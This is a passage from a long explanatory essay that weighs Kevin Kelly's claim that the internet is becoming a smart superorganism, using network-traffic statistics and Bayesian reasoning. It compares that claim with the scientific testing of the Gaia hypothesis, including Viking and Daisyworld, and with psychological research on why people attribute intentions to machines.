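Independent events have H = 0.5, so averaging over 100 intervals makes the deviation ten times smaller, as with the telephone calls. If H is 0.9, the same averaging multiplies the deviation by 100^(−0.1), or about 0.63, so a deviation of 10 percent shrinks only to 6.3 percent. Engineers care about this because long bursts fill router queues, and packets then arrive late or not at all.

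Kelly wrote that the change from Poisson to scale-invariant internet traffic may be evidence of greater autonomy. He reasoned that such patterns can result from feedback among the parts of a system, and that a system with feedback governs itself. But he added that he didn't think much could be concluded from the change yet.

By then, engineers had had a more ordinary explanation for over a decade. Walter Willinger, one of Leland's co-authors, and others modelled a network as many machines, each of which is either silent or sending at a constant rate. The machines in this model do not react to one another, so it contains no feedback at all. Their combined traffic is still self-similar, provided that the lengths of the transmissions have a *heavy tail*. This means that the share of transmissions longer than x falls only as a power of x:

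P(length > x) ∝ x^(−a), with a between 1 and 2

If a = 1.2, transmissions longer than 10 minutes are about a sixteenth as common as those longer than 1 minute, and those longer than 100 minutes are about a sixteenth as common as those longer than 10. Very long transmissions are rare, but each one keeps the line busy for a long time, so more busy moments tend to follow a busy one.

From this we can work out H. A transmission that is under way now will still be under way after a further time k with a probability that falls as k^(−(a − 1)). (The exponent is a − 1 and not a because, at any given moment, long transmissions are more likely to be in progress than short ones.) The correlation between the traffic now and the traffic at time k falls at the same rate. In self-similar traffic this correlation falls as k^(−(2 − 2H)). Setting 2 − 2H equal to a − 1 gives

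H = (3 − a) / 2

With a = 1.2, H is 0.9.

Crovella and Bestavros (1997), in *Self-Similarity in World Wide Web Traffic*, tested this explanation on the early web. They modified Mosaic, the most popular browser in their department at Boston University, to log every request. Over six weeks in early 1995, 591 people requested 575,775 files. The longest tenth of the transfer times had a heavy tail, with an a of about 1.2. But in the four busiest hours, H was between 0.7 and 0.8, below the 0.9 that the formula gives. The model assumes that transfers run at a constant rate, and Crovella and Bestavros note that real ones don't. An H of 0.7 to 0.8 would correspond to an a of 1.4 to 1.6, so the formula was roughly right for their network but not exact. Many of the quieter hours showed no self-similarity, which they attributed to too little traffic.

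They then looked for why transfer times vary so much, and found that it had little to do with what people chose to read. The sizes of the files on 32 web servers had almost the same distribution as the sizes of the different files users had fetched. Video and sound made the tail heavier, but text files alone seemed to have a heavy tail too. Files in a 1993 survey of more than 1,000 Unix file systems had an even heavier tail than the web's. People seem to keep many small files and a few enormous ones whether or not they put them online.

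This leaves very little for a superorganism to explain. The laboratory office network that Leland and colleagues recorded in August 1989 is a control case because it had only about 140 computers and routers, and less than 5 percent of its traffic went outside it. If self-similar traffic were a sign of autonomy, this network would have been autonomous before the web existed. Leland and colleagues also mention that many natural records have an H of about 0.7. H is named after Harold Hurst, who studied the water levels of the Nile.

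Kelly is right that feedback shapes internet traffic, but it does so mainly over short periods. *Simulating Timescale Dynamics of Network Traffic Using Homogeneous Modeling* attributes the traffic pattern over long periods to file sizes and the pattern over short periods to TCP's flow control, which descends from Jacobson's repair.

Kelly expected to see more scale-invariance at this level within ten years, which is the most interesting of his four predictions because it could have turned out true or false. Fontugne and colleagues analysed 1,176 recordings, each 15 minutes long, from the first week of every month from 2001 to 2014. They found self-similarity at the longer time scales throughout, with no significant change over the period, and H matched the value they calculated from the sizes of the transfers. This is some evidence against Kelly's prediction, but not strong evidence, because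 the recordings come from one network and stop four years before his deadline. Some engineers hadn't foreseen this result either. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) describes research which concluded that traffic would look more like a Poisson process as the number of connections grew.

Traffic management did become more autonomous, as he predicted. In software-defined networking, for example, a program sets the routes for a whole network from one place. Engineers designed the technology for that purpose, so it is unsurprising under either hypothesis.

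Kelly's other example of autonomy is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker secretly takes over many computers, sometimes as many as a million, and makes them all contact one target until it fails. Kelly says we might expect disruption on this scale from a superorganism. But a person orders the attack, and the network carrying it out shows none of Kelly's own signs of autonomy: self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, control of its own goals and self-improvement.

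### The clever rat

Kelly argues that the One Machine is smart by asking what it would do if it were as clever as a rat. It would look for energy, hoard resources, find shelter, fend off attempts to kill it, and learn. He found much of this behavior in Google, Amazon and similar services, which he lumps together as "el Goog". El Goog was building power plants where energy was cheap and hiring very clever people. It was also drawing in investors' money, which paid for better services that drew in more money.

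This is a fair description of technology companies, but Kelly has changed the subject. The One Machine was supposed to be every connected device, whereas the rat-like behaviour belongs to firms, whose managers look for cheap electricity because they have to pay for it. These firms also compete for the same engineers and customers, so even if they behave like animals, they seem to be separate animals rather than a single superorganism.

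Still, the predictions have been largely accurate. Google Translate handled about three dozen languages in late 2008 and more than 240 after an expansion in 2024. Chatbots answer questions that no search engine of 2008 could have handled, and people pay with their phones. The internet is harder to turn off because hospitals, banks and governments now depend on it. Kelly was less accurate about a test he set for el Goog, that it would become our bank. Google announced bank accounts in 2020 and dropped the plan the following year.

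How much should the successes move us? Let's be generous and say that such a prediction had a 0.95 probability of coming true if the internet was becoming a smart superorganism. Technology companies were going to work on translation, search and payments anyway, so it had perhaps a 0.90 probability if the internet was not. Someone who began with a 1 percent belief in the superorganism should then believe it with probability

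(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.0095 / 0.9005 ≈ 0.0105

The belief rises from 1 percent to about 1.05 percent. Ten successes of this kind would raise it to about 1.7 percent if they were independent, but one long boom in computing would make most of them come true together, so the actual figure should be lower.

By comparison, a prediction with a probability of 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false would raise the hypothesis's probability from the same 1 percent to about 34 percent if it came true, and lower it to about half a percent if it failed. These probabilities are invented, but the gap between 1.05 and 34 percent doesn't depend much on the details. Kelly's list for this level contains no prediction like that, so it could hardly count for or against the hypothesis.

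He did come close to a riskier prediction when he wrote that a smart superorganism would fend off attempts to kill it. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and nearly the whole country was offline for five days. The providers' staff carried out the order and met no resistance from the network. A defender could say that Egypt is a small part of the internet and that a rat may ignore a minor injury. The shutdown is therefore weak evidence, but a living network might at least behave differently from an ordinary one in such an event.

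### The consciousness that was due in 2015

Kelly seems to have made a much bolder forecast three years earlier. On 15 November 2005 the *Sydney Morning Herald* ran an article under his name, *Unto us the Machine is born*. According to the summary printed above the article, a globe-spanning artificial consciousness would have killed the internet as we know it by 2015.

The article itself contains no such forecast, and neither does *We Are the Web*, the longer version Kelly had published in *Wired* that August. Neither text mentions an artificial consciousness. Editors usually write standfirsts, and this one refers to Kelly in the third person, so someone at the newspaper almost certainly wrote the forecast. Kelly's own prediction was closer to the opposite. He expected the network to run through the whole decade without ever going quiet, as "the most reliable gadget we have".

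He was right about that, but some of his other forecasts for 2015 were too optimistic. He thought the network would have an immune system that stopped viruses and denial-of-service attacks the moment they began. In October 2016, attackers used hijacked cameras and home routers to make Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours in much of the United States. He also thought desktop operating systems would be largely irrelevant. A lot of software has moved into the browser, but people still buy computers that run Windows or macOS.

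Kelly's best forecast was that ordinary use of the web would become teaching material for machines. In 2005 he wrote that people who add captions to their pictures on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, are teaching the Machine to name images. Researchers have since trained programs to recognise images using hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, and they have trained language models on text that web users wrote for one another.

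But he also reported the computer scientist Danny Hillis's view that the first real AI would emerge in the tangle of the global network, not in a stand-alone supercomputer. On this point the two hypotheses did predict different things, and so far events have gone against Hillis. Companies copied the captions and the text into data centres and trained their models there, on machines they had bought for the purpose.

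### Stray packets and a map of the network

In 2008, Kelly offered a hint that the internet might be conscious, though he did not claim that it was. He reports that in 2002 researchers classified some 300 million packets and examined the few that were malformed. They attributed most of these to hackers or bugs, but about 5 percent of the malformed packets had no known origin. Kelly suggested that such a packet might be "self-created", a signal from the network itself.

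Anyone who sorts millions of faulty packets by cause will have some left over, so unexplained packets don't by themselves show that the internet created any. For them to be evidence, Kelly would have to say how a self-created packet differs from one produced by an undiscovered bug.

He predicted that, at this level, the cloud would develop a map of itself that helps control it. His proposed test was to disturb the map and see whether this disturbed the rest of the system. The internet arguably already had such a map. The internet consists of many separate networks, and Kitsak, Elmokashfi and colleagues (2015) explain in *Long-Range Correlations and Memory in the Dynamics of Internet Interdomain Routing* that none of them has ready access to the routes inside the others. The networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. No single network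 has a complete map, but together the announcements determine where traffic goes.

In February 2008, eight months before Kelly's essay, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and mistakenly announced a false route to the site worldwide. Much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. The error in the map misdirected traffic, so the internet passed the test. A railway with a mistake in its signalling plan would pass too. The test detects a control system, which plenty of unconscious things have. Kelly also wanted the map to include a map of itself and to be accompanied by a sense of what is not the self, but he didn't explain how to recognise either in a network.

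### A microprocessor as a control case

Much of Kelly's evidence consists of patterns in the internet that resemble patterns in living things. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, investigated how much we can learn from such patterns about what a system is doing, using a system that people already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the type of chip used in the Atari 2600 games console, and studied it as neuroscientists study a brain. They treated three video games, including *Donkey Kong*, as its behaviours.

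Neuroscientists often damage a small part of an animal's brain to see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did something similar to the chip by disabling its transistors one at a time. Without certain transistors, *Donkey Kong* failed to start while the other games still ran. Those transistors carry out simple steps, such as part of an addition, that *Donkey Kong* happened to need. A neuroscientist who knew only the test results might have wrongly concluded that they were specific to that game.

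The other methods also found structure in the data, some of it much like what neuroscientists find in brains, but they did not reveal how the chip processes information. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording could already record everything the simulated chip did.

Patterns like those of a brain can turn up in a chip that runs *Donkey Kong*, so finding them in the internet is poor evidence that the internet thinks. But the methods also missed how the chip was actually organised, so a sceptic who used them on internet traffic and found no sign of intelligence could have missed something too.

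The methods may work better on brains than on chips. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that a microprocessor has a hierarchy of modules, and that nobody knows whether the brain has one. The internet is much more like the chip in this respect. Engineers designed it in layers and published the rules for each, so there is often a more direct way to find out why it behaves as it does. Crovella and Bestavros learned why web traffic comes in bursts by looking at the files people were sending, and could not have learned it from the shape of the bursts alone.

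## What was learned by testing whether the Earth is alive?

The Gaia hypothesis, which grew out of the search for life on Mars, is that the Earth and its life form one self-regulating system. Its best-known advocate sometimes called that system alive. No other claim that something so large is alive has been scrutinized as much.

### Looking for life in the air

In the 1960s James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, was helping NASA plan instruments for detecting life on Mars. Most proposals involved looking for microbes in the soil. Lovelock objected that Martian life might be nothing like ours. He suggested examining the planet's atmosphere instead, in a 1965 paper and in a 1967 paper with his colleague Dian Hitchcock.

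A mixture of gases is in chemical equilibrium when reactions no longer change its composition. Living things disturb this balance by taking in some gases and giving off others. The Earth's air is about a fifth oxygen and contains traces of methane, although the two react in sunlight. Methane lasts only about ten years in the air, so something must keep replacing it, and microbes supply most of it. The atmosphere of Mars is nearly all carbon dioxide and close to equilibrium. From this, Lovelock inferred that Mars was probably lifeless, years before a working laboratory landed there.

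This is a good test because abundant life makes a strong disequilibrium likely, and few other things do. But it would miss a few microbes deep underground. It also requires knowing how much disequilibrium a lifeless planet can have. On Mars, sunlight splits some of the carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and oxygen, which keeps even that atmosphere slightly out of equilibrium. A positive result would show that there is life on a planet, which is a much weaker claim than that the planet is alive.

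### Viking's positive result

NASA went ahead with the soil experiments, which its two Viking landers ran in 1976. In the Labeled Release experiment, each lander wetted soil with a nutrient solution containing radioactive carbon. Microbes that digested the nutrients would give off radioactive carbon dioxide. The soil gave off the gas at both landing sites, 4,000 miles apart. As a control, the landers heated other samples to 160 °C for three hours before adding the solution, which should kill any microbes, and those samples gave off none.

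According to *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures*, scientists would have taken these results as proof of biology if they had had no others. But another Viking instrument found no organic molecules that its operators could attribute to Mars, and it is hard to see how microbes could exist without them. In a separate experiment, the soil released oxygen when merely wetted, and it still released about half as much after being heated to 145 °C, which suggested a reactive chemical. Ben Clark, a member of the Viking science team, says in David (2026), *Did Viking 1 find life on Mars 50 years ago?*, that a second dose of nutrients produced no further response. Most biologists concluded that chemistry in the soil had produced the gas, though they couldn't say which chemical was responsible.

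In 2008 the Phoenix lander found that Martian soil contains about 0.5 percent perchlorate, a salt of chlorine and oxygen. Perchlorate is too stable to explain the Viking results directly, as *The Oxygen Release Instrument* points out, but cosmic rays turn some of it into hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. McKay, Quinn and Stoker (2025), in *The Viking Biology Experiments on Mars revisited*, list nine puzzling findings and argue that perchlorate chemistry can account for all of them. In the laboratory, hypochlorite releases carbon dioxide from organic nutrients at the same rate as the Martian soil did, and strong heat destroys the hypochlorite.

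One of the nine explanations is still a conjecture. Soil that a lander had stored in the dark for 141 Martian days, at 10 to 26 °C, no longer gave off the gas. Nobody has reproduced this loss with perchlorate chemistry. McKay and colleagues suggest that the hypochlorite was unstable and decayed. Levin and Straat, who designed the experiment, defended the biological reading in *The Case for Extant Life on Mars and Its Possible Detection* (2016). They consider the loss a key sign of life, because stored microbes would die.

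Benner, Schulze-Makuch and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to reopen the case in *Viking Mars, Now 50 Years Old, Still Needs a Scientific Analysis*. Perchlorate destroys organic molecules when heated, and the instrument that found none had heated the soil. They are right that the missing organic molecules are now only weak evidence against life. But the discovery of perchlorate also makes the Labeled Release signal more probable without life, so it weakens the main evidence on both sides. McKay and colleagues agree that their explanation doesn't rule out life on Mars.

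The heating control worked as designed. It showed whether the soil contained something heat-sensitive, but not whether that was a microbe or a chemical. The Viking scientists had a fair idea of how probable the signal was if there was life, but no good estimate of how probable it was otherwise, because nobody knew the soil's chemistry. They therefore couldn't estimate the likelihood ratio well.

### Several hypotheses under one name

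Lovelock's work on Mars led him to ask why the Earth's air seemed to have stayed suitable for life for so long, even though its gases react with one another. He suspected that living things regulated its composition. He first called this the Earth feedback hypothesis, according to Nautilus, and later named it after Gaia, the Greek goddess of the Earth. In 1974 he and the American biologist Lynn Margulis described the biosphere, the sum of all living things, as a control system that keeps the Earth in homeostasis.

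James Kirchner, an earth scientist at Berkeley, objected that this was several hypotheses, ranging from the self-evident to the highly speculative (Kirchner (1989), in *The Gaia hypothesis*). The ecologist David Wilkinson summarises them in a review of Toby Tyrrell's book *On Gaia* (2013). *Influential Gaia* is the claim that life affects its non-living surroundings. *Coevolutionary Gaia* adds that the surroundings also affect life, so that the two change together. In *homeostatic Gaia*, life's effects help keep the planet stable. In *teleological Gaia*, life regulates the planet for its own sake, and in *optimising Gaia*, it makes conditions the best they could be.

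The oxygen in the air shows how evidence for one version of the Gaia hypothesis can seem to support another. Microbes and plants put it there, which is the best evidence that life strongly affects its environment and establishes influential Gaia beyond reasonable doubt. But producing oxygen also destabilised that environment. When oxygen first accumulated, it poisoned the bacteria that had dominated the Earth until then, and their descendants survive mainly in places without it, such as mud and our intestines. So the fact that the air now suits animals doesn't show that life looks after its own needs.

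Lovelock took life's survival of this crisis as a sign that Gaia could adapt, and so as evidence for the hypothesis. Kirchner replied that if both the upheaval and the stability that followed support the hypothesis, it is hard to think of an event that wouldn't. The claim that life stabilises the planet can hardly be falsified once its defenders count large disturbances caused by life as adaptation.

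Lovelock complained that Kirchner had burned "several imaginary Gaias" and left the real one unharmed, a remark that Kirchner (1990) quotes in *Gaia metaphor unfalsifiable*. But Lovelock had stated a strong version himself in 1982, when he and his former student Andrew Watson wrote that the climate was kept "at an optimum by and for the biosphere". Lovelock (1989) conceded that the wording of the earliest papers was sometimes poetic, and in 1995 he wrote that "the Gaia hypothesis so stated is wrong". He then proposed that self-regulation emerges from the whole system of life, air, water and rock. This is close to homeostatic Gaia, and most of the serious debate since has been about it.

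### The objection from natural selection

W. Ford Doolittle in 1981 and Richard Dawkins in 1982 objected to Gaia much as Zimmer later objected to a global superorganism. They argued that natural selection could not have made the Earth regulate itself, because the Earth has no offspring and has never competed with other living planets. According to *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026), such critics saw Gaia as an extreme case of group selection, with only one group.

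Selection within that group doesn't help either. Suppose a microbe uses energy to make a gas that keeps the planet cool. A mutant that makes no gas enjoys the same climate and saves the energy, so its descendants will gradually take over. Kirchner argues that such a trait wouldn't be favored even if it took no energy. If a trait improves an environment that everyone shares, it helps those who lack it as much as those who have it, so natural selection doesn't make it more common. Kirchner allows an exception for organisms that live in separate patches and mostly affect their own patch, but the atmosphere mixes globally.

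In the late 1990s Wilkinson and others solved part of this problem. Plants photosynthesise to feed themselves and release oxygen as waste, so a mutant that stopped producing oxygen this way would starve. Organisms can therefore change the planet without sacrificing anything. But Tyrrell, an oceanographer, points out that waste can just as easily be harmful. The by-product argument explains how life can have large effects on the planet, but not why those effects should be stabilising.

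### Daisyworld

Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, had by then described Daisyworld, an imaginary planet on which by-products do stabilise the climate. Lovelock invented it to show that regulation can arise without foresight or planning by the organisms, as Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) explain in *Daisyworld*.

The planet is grey and has only black and white daisies on it. They grow best at 22.5 °C and not at all below 5 or above 40. If T is the temperature where a daisy stands, its growth rate is

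β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

The share of the planet that one colour covers, α, changes at the rate

dα/dt = α(xβ − γ)

where x is the share of bare ground and γ is the death rate, 0.3. Daisies spread faster when they grow well and have room, and they shrink back when deaths outnumber new plants.

*Albedo* is the fraction of light that a surface reflects: 0.25 for black daisies, 0.5 for bare ground and 0.75 for white daisies. The planet's albedo, A, is the average of the three, weighted by area. The planet's temperature, T_e, follows from setting the heat it radiates equal to the sunlight it absorbs:

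σ(T_e + 273)⁴ = S × L × (1 − A)

Here σ is a physical constant, S is 917 watts per square metre, and L is the brightness of the sun, with 1 as the standard value. Finally, dark ground is warmer than the planet as a whole and light ground is cooler:

T_black = T_e + 20 × (A − 0.25)

T_white = T_e + 20 × (A − 0.75)

Subtracting the last equation from the one before it shows that black daisies are always 20 × 0.5 = 10 degrees warmer than white ones. The planet settles when neither colour is spreading or shrinking. At that point xβ equals γ for both colours, so both grow at the same rate. Their temperatures must therefore be equally far from 22.5 °C, which puts the black daisies at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. Their growth rate is 1 − 0.003265 × 25, or about 0.918, and bare ground covers 0.3 / 0.918, or about 33 percent, of the planet.

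None of these numbers depends on the sun. What the sun changes is how much of the remaining 67 percent each colour covers. With L = 1, the equations balance at an albedo of 0.533 and a planetary temperature of 21.8 °C. The same calculation for a dimmer and a brighter sun gives:

| Brightness of the sun (L) | Black daisies | White daisies | Temperature with daisies | Temperature without life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
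| 0.8 | 55% | 12% | 24.6 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 27% | 40% | 21.8 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 1.2 | 10% | 58% | 20.1 °C | 40.9 °C |

As the sun brightens by half, from 0.8 to 1.2, the lifeless planet warms by 30 degrees, while the planet with daisies cools by more than 4. White daisies spread in the stronger sunlight because they stay cooler, and as they spread, they reflect more of it.

Unlike a household thermostat, Daisyworld has no setting or sensor. Each daisy grows or dies according to the temperature where it stands. Watson and Lovelock also reversed one of the feedbacks by letting white clouds form over the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature within bounds. The shape of the growth curve explains this. If daisies push the temperature far enough in either direction, they grow more slowly and so push less.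 Someone who saw only the temperature record might instead suspect a controller that had noticed the change and adjusted.

The model counters the objection that planetary regulation would require planning, but it doesn't show that the Earth regulates itself. Watson and Lovelock warned that they weren't trying to model the Earth. They chose daisies whose colour affects their own temperature and the planet's, and made both colours grow best at a fixed 22.5 °C. If the daisies could evolve to thrive at any temperature, warming would no longer slow their growth and the feedback would weaken. Kirchner told NZ Skeptics (1991) that the planet stays stable only because the daisies have contrived properties, and that more realistic daisies don't stabilise it. Doolittle says the regulation is "baked in".

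Later models partly address this criticism. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that daisies can regulate the temperature over a wider range when they mutate and undergo natural selection. Arthur and Wilkinson point to a 2007 model of microbes in flasks, in which nutrient recycling arises from simple rules for reproduction and mutation. So regulation like Daisyworld's doesn't depend on one particular set of equations. Measurements are needed to determine whether the Earth works like any of these models.

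### What the measurements show

In a second paper, *The Gaia Hypothesis* (2003), Kirchner tested homeostatic Gaia against data on carbon dioxide. By then people had raised its atmospheric concentration by about 35 percent. If living things kept the atmosphere within bounds, uptake by land plants should have risen sharply in response, and much more than uptake by the sea, which is mostly chemical. But the extra carbon absorbed each year was only about 2 percent of total uptake, both on land and in the sea. Kirchner calculated that adjusting the natural flows by 3 to 4 percent would have prevented the rise.

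One thermostat, proposed in 1987, involved dimethyl sulfide, a gas from ocean plankton that helps clouds form. A warmer sea was supposed to lead to more of the gas and more cloud, which would cool the sea. According to Kirchner, Antarctic ice cores indicated that the gas had instead made the Earth cooler in cold periods and warmer in warm ones. The ice cores show the same for carbon dioxide and methane. One point in the Gaia researchers' favour is that they proposed a mechanism specific enough for evidence to count against it.

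Defenders reply that Gaia concerns more than three billion years, and that the past million may be untypical. Kirchner answers that temperature and carbon dioxide have peaked together for at least 300 million years, so a biological thermostat based on carbon dioxide would have been working backwards. This is weaker evidence than his ice cores, because if volcanoes released the carbon dioxide, the two would peak together even if living things were reducing the effect. His stronger argument is that the distant past offers the hypothesis little support, because the data are sparse enough to fit many explanations.

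### A sample of one

Tyrrell's *On Gaia* compares the Gaia hypothesis with two rivals. The first, which hardly any scientist still believes, is that geology and astronomy alone determine conditions on Earth. The second is coevolution, in which life and its surroundings shape each other without any tendency towards stability. Tyrrell judges that the evidence fits coevolution better than Gaia. Wilkinson thinks it unfair to treat coevolution as a rival, because Lovelock did so much to persuade scientists of it. That may be so, but who deserves credit for coevolution doesn't affect how the two hypotheses should be tested. An observation that both predict equally well can't support homeostatic Gaia over coevolution.

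The most impressive fact in Gaia's favour, that the Earth has stayed habitable for over three billion years, may not be evidence for it, because beings like us could only have evolved on a planet with such a history. Suppose life has no tendency to stabilise planets, and only one living planet in a million stays habitable that long by chance. Any observers like us would still live on one of those planets. If this reasoning is right, we were certain to find a long habitable past whether or not life stabilises planets, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

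Researchers call the two possibilities *lucky Gaia* and *probable Gaia*. Wilkinson guesses that probable Gaia is at least partly true and Tyrrell guesses that it isn't, but both accept that the evidence is inconclusive. Wilkinson adds that even a lucky Earth must have had feedbacks that were stabilising overall, and that life must have played a large part in them. Stabilising feedbacks are plausible, but it doesn't follow that life played a large part. Rain removes carbon dioxide from the air by dissolving rock, and does so faster in a warm climate. Organisms speed this up, but the process would cool an overheated planet to some extent without them. As Kirchner says, the climate may have stayed stable in spite of life's effects.

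Doolittle has since become more sympathetic to Gaia and has looked for a kind of selection that doesn't require offspring. In *selection by survival*, things that last become a larger share of what exists, simply because the others disappear. This still needs many things to choose from. *Sequential selection*, which other researchers proposed in 2007, needs only one system and repeated trials. Suppose that life and climate can settle into various arrangements, and that nine in ten last a million years before collapsing while one in ten lasts 100 million. If each collapse leads to a new arrangement at random, the planet will spend

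(0.1 × 100) / (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) = 10 / 10.9 ≈ 92 percent

of its time in the stable ones. (The numbers are invented.) Something of the kind could have happened on Earth, where ice covered most or all of the surface at least twice between about 720 and 635 million years ago and life recovered each time.

This is the best answer so far to Doolittle's original objection, but it supports only a modest version of Gaia. The process favours arrangements that happen to last, whether or not they suit the organisms in them, and it works only if no collapse ever kills everything. Doolittle aims only to show that Gaia is a legitimate hypothesis in evolutionary terms, not that it is true. Arthur and Wilkinson, who defend Gaia, think he wastes effort on whether persistence counts as Darwinian, because the answer has no bearing on whether persistence explains anything.

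Studying more planets would help to settle the matter. Wilkinson estimates that a handful might be enough if life's stabilising effect is strong, but that it could take hundreds if the effect is slight. Until astronomers can study some, researchers can only test parts of the system. For example, they can grow microbes in sealed containers to see whether nutrient cycles stabilise, or measure how fast forests take up carbon dioxide. Kirchner recommends identifying which mechanisms stabilise the climate instead of looking for a single answer.

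The internet is also one of a kind, but its parts are much easier to test. Engineers can build a small copy of a network, cut a line or change a rule, and watch what happens.

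## Why do people see intentions in machines, markets and networks?

Someone who saw Daisyworld's steady temperature could infer a controller, even though only the daisies regulate it. Psychologists use the term *anthropomorphism* for attributing human mental states, such as intentions, to something that isn't human. Their research on what causes it can help us judge how far to trust the impression that a market or a network wants something.

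### Two triangles and a disc

*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The researchers made the film by photographing cardboard figures, moving them a short distance and photographing them again.

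Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film twice and were asked to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

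The researchers asked a second group of 36 people what kind of person each figure was. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and half of the group explained the fight as two men competing for a woman. Most viewers thought the triangle was a bully even if, in their own version of the story, the others had provoked it. A third group of 44 people saw the film backwards and answered some of the same questions. All but two still described human actions, but the plots varied much more. One viewer saw a prisoner whose executioner had come for him, and another saw parents quarrelling over a child.

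Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, dispute that the film shows how easily people see intentions that aren't there. Heider and Simmel deliberately made the cardboard shapes move like agents, and hardly anything moves like that unless it is alive or someone designed it to look alive. Later researchers found that viewers stop seeing agents, or struggle to make sense of the film, when one of these movements is changed or missing. The students also didn't think a triangle was really in love. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, they were describing the scene they thought the filmmakers wanted to portray, so they were detecting the experimenter's mind.

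This is a good objection, and it suggests a more specific mistake than seeing minds everywhere. A person can be right that there is an intention behind some behaviour but wrong about whose it is. For example, they might think the internet wants our attention when it is a company that wants it.

### Knowledge, control and company

People don't anthropomorphise everything equally. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes of the differences in *On seeing human* (2007).

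The first cause is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind. We know far more about being a person than about being a dog or a router, so we use that knowledge to make sense of other things, especially those that look or move like us. Children do this more than adults, and do it less as they learn how other things work. The second cause is the wish to understand, predict and control our surroundings, which psychologists call *effectance motivation*. The third is the wish for company. Lonely people tend to see more human qualities in their pets and gadgets, and experiments that made people feel lonely had a similar effect.

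When Epley and his colleagues published the theory, the second cause had the least direct evidence. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested that cause in six studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010).

In one sample, 49 students marked on a line how often their computer gave them trouble and how much it seemed to have a mind of its own. The two ratings correlated at 0.52. In a second sample, of 63 students, the correlation between how often the computer gave trouble and how much it seemed to have beliefs and desires was 0.34. These correlations are substantial, but they don't show that the malfunctions caused the impression. Someone who knows little about computers might both have more trouble with them and find them more mysterious.

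The next study dealt with this by varying only the description. Thirty-two people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some read that owners could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, but that owners couldn't choose which. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much each gadget had a mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, with instructions to take the words literally. Gadgets described as unpredictable scored 2.02 on average, and those described as predictable scored 1.69.

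The difference is statistically reliable, but both numbers are near the bottom of the scale. Unpredictability made people slightly less sure that an alarm clock has no mind, but it did not convince them that it has one.

The word "unpredictable" probably didn't just remind people of humans. When Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, 24 chose predictable movement. In their fifth study, which gives better evidence, 63 people watched videos of a robot doing things like clearing a table, and each video stopped before the robot had finished. Half were asked to predict what it would do next, for a dollar per correct answer. They rated the robot's mind at 2.20 out of 7, against 1.65 for those who only watched. Both groups saw the same robot doing the same things, so the difference came from the viewers' situation, not the robot.

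In another study, 55 visitors to a science museum in Chicago used a computer to ask a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions. The answers had nothing to do with the questions. For some visitors, the computer gave five yeses and five noes in random order, and for others it gave eight of one and two of the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors rated the robot 1.87 for having a mind when its answers were evenly split, 1.57 when they were mostly yes, and 1.26 when they were mostly no. Only the difference between the evenly split and mostly-no robots was statistically significant. Still, the study is a useful control case, because the robot scored highest for having a mind when its answers were closest to random.

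Waytz and colleagues also scanned 23 people's brains while they rated gadgets. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in an area at the front of the brain that people use when they think about other minds. The researchers took this as a sign that people may mean it more than figuratively when they say a gadget has "a mind of its own". The inference isn't certain, because the same area also processes rewards, among other things. Even if it's right, it only concerns how people think about gadgets, not whether gadgets have minds.

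### The feeling of understanding

If people anthropomorphise things in order to understand them, doing so should make them feel that they understand. The last of the six studies tested this. Forty-two people watched short videos of a puppy, a robot with a face, Clocky, and some moving shapes like Heider and Simmel's. Each person wrote a brief essay about all four, with instructions to treat two as if they were human and to describe the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood each one and how well they could predict what it would do.

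Some of the four items were easier to understand than others, so the researchers converted the ratings to standard units, in which 0 is the average for that item and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The humanised items averaged 0.13 and the others −0.13. This gap, about a quarter of a standard deviation, is small and was only just statistically significant. The study also had no group that wrote without special instructions. Writing like a behaviourist is unfamiliar to most people, so it may have lowered their confidence, and humanising may not have raised it at all.

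More importantly, Waytz and colleagues measured how well people felt they could predict these things, but did not check whether their predictions were any better. If people feel they understand an alarm clock because they were told to humanise it, that feeling can't be evidence about alarm clocks. Similarly, when an analyst writes that investors are nervous and the market is looking for reassurance, a confusing week of prices seems to make sense, whether or not the market was looking for anything. Better predictions would be some evidence, since a wrong account of how something works is less likely to produce them.

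### Did evolution make people see too many agents?

Some theorists trace the habit to our ancestors' need to notice predators and enemies. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in 1993 that people interpret an ambiguous world by looking for human patterns in it, and that religion grew out of this tendency. The psychologist Justin Barrett, whose papers on the subject include *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000), proposed that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a part of the mind that infers an agent from very little evidence.

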